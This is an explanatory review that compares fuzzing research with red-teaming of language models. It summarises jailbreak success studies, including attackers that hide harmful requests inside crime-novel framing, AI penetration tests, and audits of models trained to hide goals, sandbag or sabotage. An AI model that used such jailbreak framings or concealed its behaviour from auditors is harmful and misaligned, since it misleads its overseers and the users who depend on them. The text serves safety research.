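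The experiments scaled up one method without improving it, which is their most important limit. Asked for comment, Cornelius Aschermann, who develops fuzzers, replied that the difficulty of individual bugs is not fixed and that better mutations and feedback "can reduce the cost by orders of magnitude". More machines multiply the number of attempts, whereas a better method changes *p*, the chance that an attempt finds a given bug, and may raise it from almost nothing for some bugs.

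### Changing how the fuzzer searches

Suppose some of a program's code runs only if the input begins with a particular four-byte value. A random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching it, and coverage guidance doesn't help if the program checks all four bytes at once. *Symbolic execution* treats the check as an equation and solves it, so it can reach the code with one calculation. But solving equations is slow. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) cites a 24-hour comparison in which the fuzzer AFL found 68 bugs and a symbolic executor found 16 in the same programs. Some hybrid fuzzers therefore guess at random most of the time and use the solver when guessing fails.

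*Ensemble fuzzing* applies the same idea more widely by running several different fuzzers on one program, usually with a shared pool of inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that has fuzzed important open-source projects since 2016, uses AFL, LibFuzzer and Honggfuzz. Under the discovery formula, if *m* fuzzers split the attempts equally without sharing inputs, the ensemble's chance of hitting a given bug is the average of its members' chances. The ensemble can therefore find any bug that at least one member can find, and at worst it takes about *m* times as long as its best member alone.

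When each new bug takes exponentially more computing power to find, a fuzzer loses few bugs by sharing its time with other fuzzers. Cutting its time to a quarter removes two doublings. If each doubling finds one more bug, it finds about two fewer, so an ensemble of four finds more in total if the other three fuzzers find more than two bugs that the first would have missed with its full time.

Whether stronger fuzzers find new bugs or the same ones faster depends on how much fuzzers differ, and some evidence suggests they differ a lot. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran each of ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours per program. In three of the programs, no more than two of the fuzzers found a bug in any run. The others might have found one with more time, so this could still be a difference in speed, but a tester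 with only a day would have found bugs with some fuzzers and none with the rest.

Sharing inputs between copies of a fuzzer also matters. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran 32 copies of a coverage-guided fuzzer in parallel. Without a shared pool of inputs, the extra copies helped little more than extra copies of a fuzzer with no coverage guidance, presumably because each copy had to rediscover what the others had already found.

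### Opening new ways in

In *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases*, Kelly, Treude and Murray (2019) kept the fuzzer the same and changed the entry points. They worked with Cohda Wireless, whose software lets vehicles exchange messages. The code had 17,000 functions, and writing fuzz targets by hand takes time, so they built a tool that writes them automatically. They tested one module in three ways, with ten hours of fuzzing for each, and averaged the number of reported bugs over five runs.

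| How they made the fuzz targets | Targets | Developer time | Bugs reported per run | False alarms among bugs inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 66 | None | 93.6 | 11 of 15 |
| Automatic, with a developer's notes | 6 | 5 minutes | 9.8 | 4 of 13 |
| By hand | 1 | 90 minutes | 4.8 | 0 of 5 |

The automatic targets' advantage over the handmade one was probably closer to ninefold than the apparent factor of almost 20, because most of the inspected reports were false alarms. The generated code often called a function in a way that the rest of the software never would, for example by passing it a list length that was too large. If the 15 inspected reports were typical, about 27 of the 102 distinct bugs from all five automatic runs were real, though with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 8 to 56. The notes method produced nine real bugs, and the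 handmade target produced three, because three of its five reports had the same cause.

That is still a large gain for the same ten hours of fuzzing. Kelly and colleagues suggest that calling low-level functions directly makes bugs deep in the software easy to reach. They saw most bugs soon after each target started running, which suggests that the handmade target would not have caught up with a few more hours. They still recommended the notes method, because checking all the false alarms would take longer than writing the notes. A red-teamer who tests a model without the finished product's filters faces the same trade-off, since some of the failures could never reach a user.

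Poor entry points also seem to explain many stalled searches. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the obstacles that stop fuzzers from reaching more code, which traced 61.7% of them to the design of the fuzz target.

Running an ordinary fuzzer on neglected software can be even more productive. Nikolić and Jain (2024), in *Fuzzing at Scale*, ran two existing fuzzers on about 5,000 Ubuntu programs and found 4,908 bugs in 675 of them. They used one 30-core machine for three days per fuzzer, or less than an hour of processor time per program. They estimate that the best and worst fuzzers on Google's test platform, FuzzBench, differ by only 20–30% on average. A developer may therefore learn more by running an old attacker on an untested part of a system than by using a better one on a part already tested. However, most of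 the Ubuntu bugs were probably new only because nobody had looked for them.

### What happens over years of fuzzing

Shirai and colleagues studied 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions across 878 projects. Sessions last about ten minutes by default, and most projects have one a day. The first session found a bug in almost 36% of projects and the second in 20%. By the 26th session, the figure had fallen below 5%. It then settled at around 2.2% and declined only slightly, even after 2,000 sessions.

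The early fall fits a fuzzer using up the easy bugs. Continual changes to the code being tested are a simpler explanation for the long plateau than a fuzzer that keeps finding new ways to search. Earlier work cited by Shirai and colleagues traced 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing to recent code changes. Their own data also support this explanation. The share of code covered had fallen in 28% of the sessions that found a bug, probably because developers had just added code that the fuzzer had not yet reached. In sessions without a bug, coverage usually stayed exactly the same.

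AI developers who red-team each new version of a model should expect a similar plateau. A steady flow of findings may come from new flaws in the model rather than a better attacker. To check which explains the findings, a developer can run the old attacker on the new model and the new attacker on the old one.

Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs from 316 projects and found that, in many projects, long quiet periods were broken by sudden spikes in bugs. They point out that the fuzzing method, which creates new inputs from successful ones, tends to progress in jumps, and that OSS-Fuzz shifts computing power towards targets where it is making progress. A burst or a quiet month is therefore weak evidence about how many bugs remain.

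Some bugs are *fuzz blockers*, which a fuzzer hits so often that it rarely reaches the code behind them. Of the 16,211 bugs that OSS-Fuzz checked for this problem, 11% were blockers. An automated red-teamer that keeps succeeding with one trick has much the same problem, and fixing the flaw may reveal failures that it was already capable of finding.

### Counting bugs instead of crashes

Fuzzing researchers took years to learn how to compare fuzzers fairly. Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on new fuzzing methods and found a flaw in every paper's experiments. They then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to show that such flaws matter, mostly by comparing AFL with AFLFast, a newer version meant to improve on it.

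The two fuzzers produced 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a small programming tool, and that AFL counted as "unique" because each took a different path through the code. To find out how many bugs these represented, Klees and colleagues applied the repair test for failure classes on a large scale. They built 812 later versions of cxxfilt, spanning years of repairs, and ran every input on each version to see which repair stopped which crash. Nine repairs stopped the crashes from all but about 100 of the inputs.

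A common shortcut compares *stack traces*, the lists of functions that were active when the program crashed. It did better but still counted 595 bugs instead of nine. It also sometimes treated different bugs as the same one, since about 16% of the traces occurred with more than one bug. Anyone who kept only one crash per trace could have thrown away the only evidence of a rare bug.

AFLFast produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When bugs were counted correctly, however, it found only slightly more per run, and that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066). Every run found the same three bugs, and no run found all nine. One bug caused 31,103 of the crashes and another caused two. A fuzzer that hit the first bug more often would have looked much stronger by crash count, even if it found nothing new.

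Which fuzzer does better can also depend on how long the test runs. On another tool, nm, AFL was significantly ahead after six hours and AFLFast after 24, though this comparison counted crashes rather than real bugs. Klees and colleagues advised repeating every run many times, trying different seeds, running for at least 24 hours and counting real bugs. Three years later, *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) still found no new fuzzer whose developers had followed all the recommended practices.

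One way to avoid the sorting problem is to plant bugs whose locations are already known. Magma, a benchmark by Hazimeh and colleagues, puts 138 real bugs from older versions of nine programs back into recent versions. Each bug has a *canary*, a small check that reports when a fuzzer has reached the faulty code and when it has triggered the bug, so researchers can count exactly how many bugs a fuzzer finds. Because every bug in Magma had already been found, the benchmark can compare fuzzers on known bugs but cannot show that a new fuzzer finds bugs no one else could.

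### Does the fuzzer that covers most code find most bugs?

Because bugs are rare and hard to sort, many researchers measure code coverage instead of counting bugs. Böhme and colleagues tested this substitute with ten fuzzers. Software grouped the fuzzers' 341,595 bug reports into 409 apparent bugs, which two engineers then reduced to 235.

As a run covered more code, it also found more bugs, with an average rank correlation above 0.9 (1 would be perfect). But the fuzzer with the best coverage often isn't the best at finding bugs. The ten fuzzers' rankings by coverage and by bugs had a correlation of only about 0.5. Even where two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with better coverage was usually worse at finding bugs on 10–20% of programs.

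Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, suspected that the bug counts were partly to blame. They repeatedly split the test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. On the FuzzBench data, the correlation was 0.84 for rankings by coverage but only 0.37 for rankings by bugs. Coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did, with a correlation of 0.63. On Magma, where known bugs are plentiful, the correlation between bug rankings rose to 0.60, and coverage had no real advantage as a predictor.

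Ranking fuzzers by the bugs they found on one FuzzBench program barely predicted their ranking on another (a correlation of 0.07). Ranking red-teamers by the number of failure classes they find will probably have the same problem. The count measures the right thing, but a few rare classes can reverse the ranking, so a fair comparison needs many targets and repeated runs.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

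Ding and Le Goues classed 13% of OSS-Fuzz bugs as *flaky*, meaning the same input did not reliably reproduce the error. Developers had left 86% of these unrepaired, compared with 12% of the others. OSS-Fuzz usually ignores an error it cannot reproduce, unless the error appears very often. A red-teamer who applied this rule to a language model would discard many real failures, because the model samples its answers and an attack may work only one time in five.

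A crash is also much clearer evidence than a judge's opinion, and a judge's errors can distort the discovery curve. Suppose an attacker faces the simple series of failure classes described above, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It will have found about 14 classes after 10,000 attempts and 17 after 100,000. If half the attempts draw harmless replies and the judge wrongly flags 1% of those, there will also be about 50 false alarms after 10,000 attempts and 500 after 100,000. False alarms grow in proportion to the number of attempts, while real discoveries grow with its logarithm. If the false alarms have little in common, each may look like a separate class, and an attacker that has almost stopped finding new classes will appear to be finding them steadily.

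Code's branches also exist before testing starts, so a fuzzer can tell when it has reached a new one. The nearest equivalent for language models is a grid of attack categories, which somebody has to invent. However, a language model attacker can read the target's reply and work out what to try next, while a fuzzer learns only which code ran. The attacker can also switch techniques halfway through a test, so its chances of finding a failure are less likely to stay fixed than a fuzzer's. Replacing it with a stronger model may therefore work more like adding a new fuzzer to an ensemble than like running the same fuzzer on more machines.

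Fuzzing also runs at a much larger scale than red-teaming. Böhme and Falk chose OSS-Fuzz programs that could run more than 1,000 inputs a second, or over 21 million in six hours, which is about 24 doublings from a single attempt. A red-teaming run of 10,000 attempts is only about 13 doublings, so the next one takes another 10,000 attempts rather than another 21 million. If failure classes in language models are distributed roughly as software bugs are, many red-teamers can still find a good deal more by giving a weak attacker more attempts.

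## Controlled comparisons of weaker and stronger attackers

Böhme and Falk gave the same fuzzer more attempts. Language model researchers can instead keep the number of attempts fixed and use a more capable attacker. If the targets, goals and judge also stay the same, any difference in the results should come from the attacker.

### More than 600 pairings

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) paired 22 attackers with 29 targets, in over 600 combinations. The attackers' goals were the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The attackers used four published jailbreak methods (PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo), with up to 25 attempts per goal, but the team did not run every method on every pair. A separate judge scored all the replies afterwards. For each pair, the attack success rate (ASR) is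 the share of the 50 goals on which at least one attempt succeeded, using whichever method did best.

Panfilov and colleagues measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, from physics to law. The 22 attackers, all open models, scored between 15% and 62%, while random guessing scores about 11%. Models with safety training often refuse to write attacks, which would make a capable model look like a poor attacker, so they first removed this training from every attacker. This changed each attacker's MMLU-Pro score by at most four percentage points. Closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini served only as targets, with their safety training intact.

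Averaged over the targets, an attacker's ASR rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score (rank correlation above 0.84). Scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, but all the correlations were high because capable models do well in every subject. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers are persuasive, but acknowledge that a multiple-choice test does not measure persuasion directly.

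More capable models were also harder to break. The best ASR that any attacker achieved against a target fell gradually as the target's score approached 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and steeply beyond that point. The team repeated part of the study with one method and 50 requests from a different collection. Success rates were higher, but they rose with the attacker's capability in much the same way.

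### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues combined the two trends into one measure. If the attacker's MMLU-Pro score is *a* and the target's is *t*, the *capability gap* is

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable and negative when the target is. The logarithms stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 89% to 99% counts more than four times as much as a rise from 20% to 30%. The reasoning is that the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain.

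For each target, the team fitted a straight line between the gap and the ASR, with the ASR converted to the same logarithmic scale. The median line was

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}}=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

Plotted as an ordinary percentage, this is an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*.

For example, the strongest attacker, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 62%, and the much smaller Mistral 7B scored 30%. When Qwen attacks Mistral, the gap is 0.49 − (−0.85) = 1.34, and the line predicts an ASR of 82%. Qwen scored 63% with its safety training intact, so when Mistral attacks it, the gap is −1.38 and the predicted ASR is 4%. If the attacker and target have equal scores, the predicted ASR is 31%.

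When the gap between attacker and target was below −3.5, the attack success rate (ASR) never exceeded 20%. An attacker that scores 20% and a target that scores 89% have a gap that large. The median line predicts an ASR of only about 0.1% at that gap.

Four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) did not fit the pattern because they resisted even much more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this resistance to heavy safety training, which also led Llama 2 to refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama models did fit the pattern. MMLU-Pro is therefore a poorer proxy for resistance to attack than for skill at attacking, because resistance also depends on how much effort the developer put into safety.

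All the attackers date from January 2025 or earlier, and every closed target in the study outscored all of them. The straight line describes attackers with test scores up to 62%, and it can't continue indefinitely because ASR can't exceed 100%. The researchers also warn that their curve may not fit models trained specifically to attack, since that training could make a model much better at attacking without raising its test score.

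### What a higher success rate leaves open

In the study, a more capable attacker breaks more goals in 25 attempts, but this could be entirely a difference in speed. Suppose a weak attacker has a 2% chance of success per attempt on every goal and a strong one has a 10% chance. In 25 attempts per goal, the weak attacker breaks about 20 of the 50 goals and the strong one about 46. With 125 attempts per goal, the weak attacker would also break about 46. The researchers did not give the weaker attackers the many extra attempts needed to tell whether the stronger one can break goals that they can't.

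The goals and methods were also chosen beforehand. A new kind of harm could not raise an attacker's score, because only the 50 listed requests counted. The methods supplied many of the techniques. Their instructions to the attacker include human-written examples, and PAP draws on a fixed list of 40 strategies. A strong attacker that used the list more skilfully than a weak one would score higher even if it never tried anything off the list.

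Some of the weaker attackers' failures were formatting errors that had little to do with finding flaws. The methods require attacks in a set format, and the researchers counted an attempt as failed when a model did not follow it. A weak model that lost half its attempts this way would be slower, needing about twice as many attempts to match an otherwise equal model.

In one experiment, Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and replaced the judge, the model that scored its attempts during the attack. With a better judge, the attempt the judge ranked highest was more likely to work, but the share of goals broken by at least one of the 25 attempts hardly changed. The better judge therefore improved the choice between attempts without helping the attacker write more successful ones.

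TAP had the highest ASR overall, but PAP tended to do better against well-defended targets. If one method were just a faster version of the other, it should lead on every target, apart from chance. With 50 goals per pair, chance could explain some of the reversals, but the pattern suggests that the two methods exploit partly different weaknesses.

Panfilov and colleagues also describe differences between human and automated attackers that look more like differences in which attacks each can find. People discovered some strategies that automated methods had not found on their own, including attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Other automated methods, which use access to the target's internal workings, find effective but unnatural inputs that people often miss. Neither observation comes from a controlled comparison, and people made their discoveries when automated attackers were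 much weaker than they are today.

### Success and variety in 400 break-ins

Penetration testing means breaking into a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) gave four language models the same penetration test 100 times each. The target was a decoy server with three deliberately flawed services: a web shop with a database vulnerability, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in. Each test lasted up to 25 steps. At each step, the model chose a command, and a control program ran it and returned the result.

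| Attacker | Runs that exploited all three flaws | Distinct paths in 100 runs | Average steps per run | Runs that reused a password found on the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 16.2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | 11.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 24.0 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 | 11.8 | 57 |

Gemini had the highest success rate, while GPT-4o-mini took the most varied paths. Erdem leaves Claude out of the path comparison, mainly because it was mistakenly run at a higher randomness setting. An overloaded service also cut 39 of Claude's runs short. Claude exploited all three flaws in the other 61.

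Erdem concludes that GPT-4o-mini would cover more of a system's weaknesses over repeated runs. Whether that follows depends on how a path is defined. The model labelled its action at every step with one of six phases, such as reconnaissance or an attack on the web shop, and a path is the sequence of these labels, including repeats. Two runs with the same attacks in the same order therefore count as different paths if one spent an extra step on reconnaissance.

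By this definition, long runs are almost certain to differ. GPT-4o-mini's runs averaged 24 steps, and six labels can form nearly five quintillion sequences of that length. Length doesn't fully explain the differences, since Qwen took more distinct paths than Gemini even though its runs were shorter. The control program also shaped the paths by telling a model to move on after three steps in the same attack phase. The paths differ at most in technique, and often only in the timing of the same techniques.

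All these paths led to the same three flaws. Each of the four models exploited each flaw in at least 42 of its 100 runs, so over the whole experiment no model missed a flaw that another found. Even Qwen, the least successful, would have at least a 93% chance of finding any given flaw in five independent runs. It often failed because it declared the job finished too early, which it did in 52 runs. GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps in 23 runs with at least one flaw still to exploit. On this target, a tester could make up for both weaknesses with more runs or more steps.

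The password column is the best evidence of a difference in kind. In about half their runs, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen found a password on the file server and tried it on the remote login, which Gemini and Claude never did. This did not change the number of flaws found, because a model could also guess the password. If the password had been too strong to guess but stored in an open file, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen would have got in by a route that Gemini, the most successful attacker, never used in 100 runs.

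Gemini might still have been able to use it. Gemini usually attacked the web shop first and the login soon after, so it had often got in before it looked at the file server. Erdem also notes that Qwen kept its full conversation history, while the cloud models kept only about the last five exchanges. Memory cannot fully explain the difference, since GPT-4o-mini had the same short history as Gemini and still reused passwords. Testing Gemini on a server without the guessable password would settle the question.

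### Targets with a planted secret

To measure reach directly, a tester needs a target with known failures that are hard enough for some attackers to miss. The Magma benchmark provides such targets for fuzzers by putting old bugs back into software. For language models, researchers can train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then ask an attacker that hasn't been told what the behaviour is to find it. In this work, the attacker is usually called an *investigator* or *auditor*.

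*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three such tests at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the first, the investigator had to work out the hidden goal of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was to get high scores from reward models, whatever their preferences. Developers often use a *reward model* to score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* explains that the company taught Haiku that reward models have 52 odd preferences, and trained it to satisfy some of them. The model then also began to satisfy others that it had not been trained to satisfy.

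The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its internal activity. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early idea, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

The gain from pooling is large, but may be smaller than independent attempts would have produced. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, four independent attempts give a 43% chance that at least one succeeds, and ten give a 75% chance. Anthropic says only that it ran "many" agents in parallel. If it ran many more than four, either the investigators tended to share the same wrong ideas, or the agent that combined their findings often failed to recognise the right one. Producing a successful attempt and recognising it were also separate problems in Panfilov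 and colleagues' experiment with the judge.

Pooling made the search more successful without using a more capable investigator, but a single investigator could already find the goal some of the time. The tools may have done more than pooling to expand what the investigator could find, because Anthropic found that searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were key to winning. Anthropic had also used this test while developing the investigator, so the success rates may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model.

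In another test, an agent held hundreds of conversations with each of ten models that had planted behaviours, and uncovered seven of the ten. A person still had to read many suspicious conversations to identify the real problems. Anthropic's third agent had an easier task, because the researchers told it which behaviour to measure. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that it still had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion and deliberately poor work on research, and with a model that cheated on programming tests. Even an agent that knows what it is looking for can therefore struggle to bring out some planted behaviours.

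### One investigator with different tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has many more targets. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model flatters its users, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but treats other people normally. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, one of which worked better.

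The investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each run it wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a judge checked whether any of them was right. The researchers varied its tools and ran every combination of tool and target 16 times. The results therefore show the effect of better tools on one investigator, but not how a more capable investigator would do with the same tools.

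With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This average doesn't show whether more runs would uncover more behaviours. If every behaviour had a 35.5% chance of discovery in each run, ten runs would find any given one almost 99% of the time. If the investigator always found the same five of the 14 behaviours and never found the rest, the average would be nearly the same, but extra runs would find nothing more. The actual results lie between these extremes. For example, the investigator identified a model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 chat-only runs, but one that defers to its users even when they are wrong in only 17 of 64.

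The three best tools had a second model write a large batch of varied prompts, try them all on the target and return the answers. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. When the investigator had to apply the same techniques itself, without the automatic batches, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the tools, the investigator never used it.

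A tool with a lower average success rate can still help the investigator catch a model that chat alone often misses. When the investigator was given summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor that probes a model with a fixed list of 106 scenarios, its overall success rate was 30.9%, lower than with chat alone. But it caught the deferential model in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. It caught the animal-welfare model in only 37 runs rather than 60, because it spent less time on its own exploration and followed false leads in the summaries.

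An ensemble of fuzzers has the same advantage. If these rates applied equally to all four versions of each model, two chat-only runs would catch the deferential behaviour 46% of the time, and one run of each kind would catch it 74% of the time. The chance of catching the animal-welfare behaviour would fall only from almost 100% to 97%. Choosing tools by average success rate would leave Petri out and lose this benefit.

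### Faster, or able to find something new?

Two of the planted behaviours show how hard it is to tell whether an investigator is finding new kinds of failures or the same ones faster, even when the planted behaviour is known. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. In the version that was easiest to audit, the investigator found this scepticism in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in eight runs with a tool that splits the model's internal activity into recognisable topics, because seeing topics such as AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 15 with either of two batch tools.

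The single chat-only success shows that chat could find the behaviour too, even though the batch tool's higher success rate looks like a new ability. If chat's true success rate is one in 16, 43 chat-only runs would have the same chance of at least one success as one run with a batch tool. This estimate is very rough, because with only one success in 16 runs, the number needed could be anywhere from about 8 to more than 1,000. The 43 runs would also produce 430 guesses, and someone would have to pick out the right one.

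The model that praises Anthropic researchers is a better candidate for a failure that some investigators can find and others can't. It behaves normally unless a user claims to work for Anthropic, so an investigator who never thinks of making that claim could ask questions indefinitely without seeing anything odd. Chat alone rarely exposed the behaviour, and none of the tools that examine the model's internal activity helped. But one batch tool had the model write messages as though it were the user. The model invented users who said they came from Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated staff of different companies. This exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

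The batch tool solved the problem of coming up with the right idea, which is where extra attempts help least. In the discovery formula, it raised the chance of finding this failure class from a small value to around 90%. An investigator that already suspected favouritism towards particular companies could have found it with ordinary chat. The experiment used only one investigator, so it can't show whether a more capable model would think to check for favouritism unprompted.

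The tools' advantages also depended on the target. Against models that were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing, the best batch tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. Against models that were trained on example conversations and had the stronger protection, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat. A developer who had tested the tools only on the easier models would have greatly overestimated how well they work on the harder ones.

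### What investigators still miss

In some failures, the investigator had the evidence but didn't interpret it correctly. One tool showed activity related to programming contests inside the model that cheats on programming tests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. In another case, Petri's summaries accurately described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than forming the right hypothesis from that evidence. A more capable investigator might do better in these cases without writing better prompts, because the target has already revealed the failure.

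Human auditors can also miss failures that a model hides. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could detect *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test. One team trained five models, some of which did worse under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The two studies involved different auditors and different failures, so concealment may not be the only reason their results differ. In AuditBench, however, where other conditions stayed the same, models trained more strongly against confessing were harder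 to audit.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind tends to leave readable traces inside a model, whereas a flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Another limitation is that the test scores only the planted behaviour. When the team checked about 11,000 investigator conversations for unplanned behaviour, they found that in a fifth of them the target had invented a user's reply and carried on the conversation by itself. Almost all of these conversations were with models that had the stronger training against confessing. The cause was a mistake in the training data, which the team corrected before retraining the models and repeating the experiments. An investigator would have scored nothing for reporting this fault, although it was a real failure with a single cause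 and a single repair.

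## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets an attacker improve by practising on its target, whereas the attackers in these comparisons did not learn from one test to the next. Perez and colleagues trained an attacker this way in 2022. Its success rate rose more than tenfold, but most of its questions ended up being about invisibility. Attackers trained since then can break much stronger models, and researchers have begun to measure how much less varied their attacks become during training.

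### Why a reward for success narrows an attacker

In each round of training, the attacker writes several attacks for each of many goals. The judge scores the results, and the training algorithm then makes the attacker more likely to write attacks like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write attacks like the others.

Several recent attackers use an algorithm called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares each attack with the others in a group written for the same goal. If attack *i* earns reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, its *advantage* is

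$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where *r̄* is the group's average reward and *σ*<sub>r</sub> is the standard deviation. (In practice, programs add a tiny number to *σ*<sub>r</sub> to avoid dividing by zero.) A positive advantage makes the wording of that attack more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks on one goal and earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If four succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

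The formula does not measure how much the attacks differ from one another. Suppose 13 of the 16 succeed, 12 with a familiar trick and one with a trick the attacker has never used. Each success has the same advantage of +0.48, so the familiar trick gets 12 times as much reinforcement in total.

Training can even suppress a trick that works well. If an attacker uses tricks A and B equally often, and A works 60% of the time and B 50%, their average advantages are about +0.10 and −0.10, so training makes B rarer. As A takes over, the average success rate rises and B's advantage falls further, to about −0.18 once A makes up 90% of the attacks.

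An attack is more likely to succeed if it resembles one that already has. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous round. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. An attacker that copies its successes therefore keeps succeeding with similar attacks, and its reward does little to encourage different ones.

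### AdvGRPO: more success from fewer ideas

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used GRPO to train attackers against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They call their method AdvGRPO. The strongest version of the attacker held a conversation of up to five turns and saw each reply before writing its next message. One part of the reward measured how fully the reply met the harmful goal, and another measured whether the attacker's message was coherent, stuck to the goal and followed its instructions. No part of the reward favoured new kinds of attack.

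Their best attacker started as Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Training raised its ASR, the share of goals on which it succeeded, from 59% to 90% on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 60% to 91% on HarmBench. Its ASR was also 82–93% against three models that it had not trained on. Removing the original model's safety training without teaching it to attack gave an ASR of only 53% and 55%, slightly lower than with no changes. This supports Panfilov and colleagues' warning that their curve may not fit models trained specifically to attack.

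The attacks became less varied as their success rate rose. Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples from a version of the attacker that sent single messages and found that it almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

They tried to restore variety by controlling *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. One method added a reward bonus for higher entropy in the first five tokens, where the framing of an attack usually begins. This raised the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34, but lowered the success rate from 84% to 73%. The attacker also mentioned documentaries, training courses and consultancies, but it still hid the harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A slightly larger bonus made its output incoherent.

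The second remedy adjusted each training update to balance changes that raise entropy against changes that lower it. It kept the success rate at 84%, but the embedding distance stayed at 0.30 and the crime novels remained. Both remedies act on the choice of words, and a model can vary its words widely while repeating the same idea. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward has to recognise different strategies, which is what the search methods in the next section do.

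The team also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a defender, alternating its training with the attacker's. The best version gave harmful answers to 4.7% of HarmBench requests, down from 18.8%, and to 1.7% of another test set, down from 23.7%. On DAN ("do anything now"), a set of jailbreaks that people had written and shared, the rate fell by a much smaller proportion, from 39.3% to 24.0%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain this weakness, which is plausible but unproven. A defender trained with a different method, AdvGame, had a rate of 10.3% on DAN, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the variety of attacks.

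### Measuring the loss of variety

Tava, also at Microsoft, measured the narrowing in two studies published in November 2026. The first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), rewarded the attacker only for success. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once.

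After each attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 goals reserved for testing. The variety score is the average embedding distance between attacks for the same goal, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. A score of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training. The score does not count failure classes, so it can fall even if the attacker still finds every class it found before.

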